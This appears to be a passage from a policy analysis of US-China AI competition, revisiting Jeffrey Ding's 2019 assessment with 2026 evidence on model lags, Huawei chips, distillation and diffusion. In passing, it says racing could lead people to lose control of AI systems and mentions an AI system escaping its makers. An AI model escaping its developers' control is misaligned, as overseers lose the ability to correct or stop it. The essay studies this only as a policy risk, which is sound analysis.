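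China's goals are a separate matter, and the evidence on them is mixed. In a 2019 CNAS report published four months before the hearing, Gregory Allen described Chinese concern about an AI arms race. China's AI Development Plan did not mention arms races and promised more international cooperation on rules for AI. Jack Ma, the chairman of Alibaba, said at Davos in 2019 that he feared global competition over AI could lead to war. But Allen also found that most of China's leaders considered greater military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively, and that China already exported armed autonomous systems. Kania also presented evidence that the PLA hoped to surpass the American military.

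So there was some basis in 2019 for speaking of military competition in AI, but the claim that there is a race to build AGI needs different evidence. Rendall and colleagues wrote in 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence", and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the governance of AI, has argued that the story of a race is mainly an American one. If they are right, an American crash programme might create the rival it was meant to beat, much as AlphaGo's victory helped to spur the PLA. China could also start racing without announcing it.

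Rendall and colleagues think racing would be unwise for three reasons. First, the United States might lose. Second, the race might start a war. AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft, so governments would have to guess at each other's strength, and both sides could enter a crisis believing they would win. A state that feared falling permanently behind might also strike early. Third, competitors in a hurry would be tempted to cut back on safety, and people could lose control of the systems.

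Ding's finding affects the dangers of defeat, war and losing control of AI differently. A large and lasting American lead makes an American defeat less likely, which makes racing look safer as well as less necessary. Such a lead might make war more likely if China came to fear that it could never catch up. It does not reduce the danger of losing control, because an AI system that escapes its makers is just as dangerous if they were ahead.

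Ding's recommendation on accidents anticipated this last danger, although in 2019 he was talking about unreliable systems and unforeseen interactions, not superintelligence. The danger gives the leading country a reason to be cautious even if its rival is strong. The choice is harder if China is both close behind and less careful. Slowing down alone would then give the United States more time for safety work, but it might also let China build superintelligence first. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries, and in that case it would need the cooperation much more.

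## How the assessment has held up since 2019

By December 2026 the best Chinese AI models were a few months behind the best public American ones. Ding had allowed for something like this in his 2019 reply to Commissioner Kamphausen, when he said that China might leapfrog the United States through a shift in chip technology or faster diffusion. Both possibilities can now be tested, at least in part, along with some of the indicators in his written testimony.

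### Papers, patents and people

Ding updated some of the research figures himself in September 2023, when he testified to the Senate intelligence committee as an assistant professor at George Washington University. Reports that China had overtaken the United States in elite AI research were becoming common, and Nikkei Asia had published one that January. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) replied that such reports tended to count journal articles. He thought conference papers may be a better measure of top talent in such a fast-moving field. He quoted Stanford's AI Index for 2021, which found that the United States had produced more conference papers than China throughout the previous decade, and that the American papers were more heavily cited.

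The objection is reasonable, but a report from 2021 can't show what happened afterwards. Cady and Etzioni had projected that China would not match the United States in the most-cited 1% of papers until 2025.

On talent, Ding counted the universities that employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020 and 2021 the United States had 159 and China had 29. This count sets a low bar and measures how widely a country can teach AI, so it doesn't update the 2019 head counts of experts. The patent measure is slow to update because citations take years to build up, and many inventions made since the hearing will not have had time to qualify as highly cited.

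The research group Epoch AI and others now compare countries' models and chips, neither of which Ding compared in 2019. These comparisons are closer to what people in 2026 mean by leading in AI, but they do not show whether China has caught up in highly cited papers, patents or top researchers.

### The gap between the leading models

Many Chinese laboratories publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The leading American companies mostly keep theirs closed and sell access. Analysts therefore often use the lag between open and closed models as a rough guide to the lag between the two countries.

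Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models lagged behind publicly available closed models. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a closed model had matched its score on the Progress Index, a set of tests run by the firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Claude Fable 5.2 scored 368.

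The lag depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, but paying customers had been able to use it since 23 October, when the lag was 52 days.

Other measures show longer lags. Epoch AI's index of general capability puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind since January 2026. In cybersecurity, Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI published that result in October, before Moonshot released Kimi's weights. Despite this lag, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each in a controlled test that Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart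 (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*.

Public tests may overstate the abilities of open models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, has argued that no single set of benchmarks is a fair measure of models from different periods.

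The choice of index affects even comparisons made at a single point in time. Artificial Analysis also publishes an Intelligence Index, which Raschka didn't use for comparisons over time because its tests change between versions. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Kimi scored 55 on that index at its October launch. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, with 58, while Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

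All these figures leave out models that companies have built but not released. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. American companies may be holding back more than Chinese ones, in which case the true lag is longer, but nobody outside the companies can measure it. The figures also leave out Chinese models whose makers have not released the weights.

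Even the longest of these lags is well short of the one Ding described in 2023, when he, Helen Toner and Jenny Xiao wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that China trailed by "years, not months" in large language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. Sixteen months after his 2023 Senate testimony, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which Raschka puts 130 days behind. Ding had also said that the American lead should endure, and it has, though it is much smaller than the one he described.

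### Open-weight models and the foundation layer

In 2019 Ding thought the American lead was clearest in the foundation layer, where the United States had 66% of open-source AI software and China had 13%. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, although that alone doesn't show that China has reversed the American lead. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed leaders on Raschka's measure, which put it about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi.

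But the 2018 count covered software such as TensorFlow, which programmers use to build and train models, including open-weight ones. A Chinese laboratory could lead the world in open-weight models while building them all in an American framework, so Kimi's position doesn't show that the 66% has fallen.

Open-weight models do belong in the foundation layer in another sense, since companies adapt them and build products on them. This part of the layer was barely discussed in the 2019 debate, and China leads in it. The AI Development Plan had aimed for world leadership in some areas of AI by 2025, and by late 2026 open-weight models were a fair candidate for one of those areas. Ding's argument that a country gains from software its companies give away now applies to Moonshot and Z.ai as well as to Google.

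Chinese companies are also working on the underlying software. On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of several of its programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) call the Huawei ecosystem "already mature and well developed". If other developers adopt it, they will depend less on American software. So far, though, the clearest case of adoption is one Chinese laboratory that has trouble buying alternatives.

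### Chips

Ding had suggested that chips customised for AI might give newcomers a chance to compete. He told the commissioners that established chip designers are hard to catch because of their experience and years of investment. Some of that experience loses its value when the technology shifts.

Chinese officials already had a strong motive to look for such an opening. Ding's written testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission quoted a November 2018 speech to senior legislators by Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. American sanctions had just devastated ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, and Tan warned that China would risk a repeat if it kept importing its core components, high-end chips and foundational software.

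Huawei has since become China's leading designer of AI chips, but it is a long way from replacing Nvidia. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia about 6 million. Huawei's flagship, the Ascend 950, has about a seventh of the throughput of Nvidia's B300 and half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Combining the gaps in chip volume and throughput per chip, they conclude that Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. They expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030.

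Huawei's main difficulty is manufacturing. Its partner SMIC can't fit transistors as densely as Nvidia's partner TSMC, and American export controls keep the necessary lithography machines out of China. Huawei is trying to get around this by making bigger chips, stacking layers of circuits, and wiring 8,192 chips together in one system, whereas Nvidia closely connects 72. Stacking won't reach Huawei's Ascend chips until 2030, about two years after Nvidia reportedly plans to use it.

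Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite photographs to estimate the computing capacity of a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They estimated its electrical capacity from the cooling equipment on the roofs, then worked out how many chips of which type Huawei could have installed. They put the total at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, and the top of the range is about an eighth.

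Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye found only two others likely to match or slightly exceed it, so it was not an unusually weak example. However, the size of a country's largest sites doesn't necessarily reflect its total computing power. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

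The gap looks much smaller when measured in electricity. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States. But those totals include ordinary data centres, and less efficient chips do less AI work per gigawatt. This is a version of Ding's abstraction problem, since "data centre capacity" can mean either electrical power or computing power, which give very different comparisons.

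Huawei's chips are nonetheless in heavy use. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the code it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on them, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The company said the system was already handling large-scale user traffic, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *DeepSeek开源昇腾推理代码* (2026). The code is for inference, which means running a finished model, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek could train its best models on Huawei's Ascend chips. Still, in 2023 Ding had counted 17 Chinese language models that used Nvidia chips and only three that used Chinese ones. Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

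The opening Ding described appeared, and Huawei took it, but mostly in China. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. Customised chips have helped an American company too, since Google designs its own, and Broadcom recently doubled its shipments of them in a single quarter.

Computing power is now the largest measured American advantage, and Ding's 2019 comparison of capabilities left it out. The advantage is only partly structural in his sense. American firms already dominated chip design in 2019, as the Center for Data Innovation found, but the advantage also depends on export controls, which a later government could lift. These controls hold China back rather than build up American strengths, and Ding had wanted Washington to rely less on that approach.

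### Distillation and other ways of keeping up

China has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power and the United States nearly three quarters, yet China has stayed within months of the United States. This may be partly because it costs less to follow than to lead. According to Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than the price of any other transformative technology in history. A laboratory a few months behind can also use methods that its rivals have already proved.

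The location of chips also doesn't reliably show who uses them. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers brought $3 billion worth of chips into China through Malaysia. Chinese companies have also rented American chips in other countries, a practice Ding described in 2023 as perfectly legal.

American officials attribute much of China's progress in catching up with US AI to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of doing this on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official who said Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar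 with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique.

Moonshot denied that distillation caused the jump in performance of Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. It credited original work on the model's architecture, according to the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. The architecture may well be original, but that doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can design a new kind of model and then train it on the outputs of another company's model.

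佘's own argument is better. American companies strengthened their defences against distillation, and for about two months Chinese laboratories released little of note. Many people took this as proof that the laboratories had depended on copying. Then Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, a clear improvement on K3. This is evidence against the claim that Chinese progress comes entirely from distillation, but weaker evidence against the official's claim that distillation is the main cause, because Moonshot could have collected outputs earlier or got past the new defences.

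A better test of how much Chinese laboratories depend on American inputs may come in 2027. Parekh (2026) says in the newsletter article *AI* that in November Washington and the American laboratories moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once. If they succeed and China's lag grows during 2027, Chinese laboratories probably did depend heavily on these inputs, but it will be hard to tell which of the three mattered.

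The answer affects how much of Ding's thesis holds up. He claimed that the United States had better research, which is consistent with a follower depending on the leader's outputs. But Toner had argued at the hearing that a rival couldn't simply take the advantages of an American platform, referring to TensorFlow and PyTorch. A company that sells access to a chatbot also sells its answers, and a competitor can learn from them without stealing any code.

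### Diffusion

In 2019 Ding mentioned faster Chinese diffusion only as a counterargument to his own view, and he expected the United States to have an advantage in "sustainable diffusion". By 2023 he had made diffusion the centre of his work. His Senate testimony drew on an article he published that year, "The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power".

In the testimony, Ding distinguished innovation capacity, a country's ability to produce breakthroughs, from diffusion capacity, its ability to spread them through its economy. He argued that diffusion usually matters more for long-term growth, and that a country strong in innovation but weak in diffusion will look more powerful than it is, citing the Soviet Union as an example. The idea follows from his remark in 2019 that steam and electricity took decades to have their full effects, because a country's success during those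 decades depends less on who invented the technology.

Ding tested this on China by sorting the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into innovation and diffusion, then averaging each country's world rankings. China's average rank was close to America's on innovation (13.8 against 11.9) but well behind on diffusion (47.2 against 26.9). He added that China ranked 83rd for access to and use of information technology, 67 places below the United States, and that over 85% of American firms used cloud computing in 2018, more than double the Chinese rate.

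He also thought that Chinese universities and companies worked together too little. Between 2015 and 2019, American researchers published more than twice as many AI papers with co-authors from both universities and companies as Chinese researchers did. He had hinted at this in a footnote to his 2019 testimony, where he noted that 81.3% of China's AI talent was at universities.

These figures have two weaknesses as evidence about AI. Most describe technology in general, so they have the problem Ding himself identified. They were also old by 2023, and all predate ChatGPT. The 2019 surveys, which may be weak evidence themselves, found more Chinese than American firms adopting AI.

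Ding's emphasis had also changed. In 2019 he attributed the American lead mainly to better science and gave diffusion as a secondary reason to expect it to last. In 2023 his own averages put China nearly level with the United States in innovation, and he relied on diffusion to argue that America would stay ahead. Circumstances may have changed, or he may have learned more, so the shift doesn't make him wrong. But it moved him closer to Kai-Fu Lee, who had argued all along that implementation would matter more than discovery. The two still disagreed about whether China was good at putting AI to use. In 2019 Ding had stressed the American lead in elite experts, but he later recommended that the United States train a broad base of AI workers, for instance through community colleges.

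The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Everlyn and colleagues report that Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 345 million monthly users, about a quarter of China's population. That is very fast adoption for a new technology, but Ding had already granted in 2023 that China does well with consumer products such as mobile payments. His doubts were about factories, small firms and business software, and the number of chatbot users is weak evidence about those.

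The demand for Huawei's chips is stronger evidence against Ding's assessment. If Chinese customers want more AI chips than Huawei can make, a shortage of computing power may be slowing the spread of AI in China as much as poor training or weak links between universities and companies. A chip shortage is easier to end than an institutional weakness, if China can solve its manufacturing problem.

Some observers say that China is aiming for cheap and widely used AI rather than the most capable system. Releases in 2026 give this some support. According to 佘, every new model from Chinese companies between late July and the appearance of K3.1 Pro in October was a "Flash" version, which puts speed and cost first. Even K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot built for maximum capability, sold for half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. But a company short of chips has to economise whatever its ambitions, so these releases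 may reflect necessity more than choice.

If AI spreads as slowly as electricity, which by Ding's account took about forty years, it is too early to say which country is better at using it. Large language models have been in wide use for only about four years. Chatbots have spread much faster than electric motors did, but an economy gains most from a general technology when firms reorganise their work around it. Doubao's user numbers and DeepSeek's traffic don't measure how far Chinese firms have done that.
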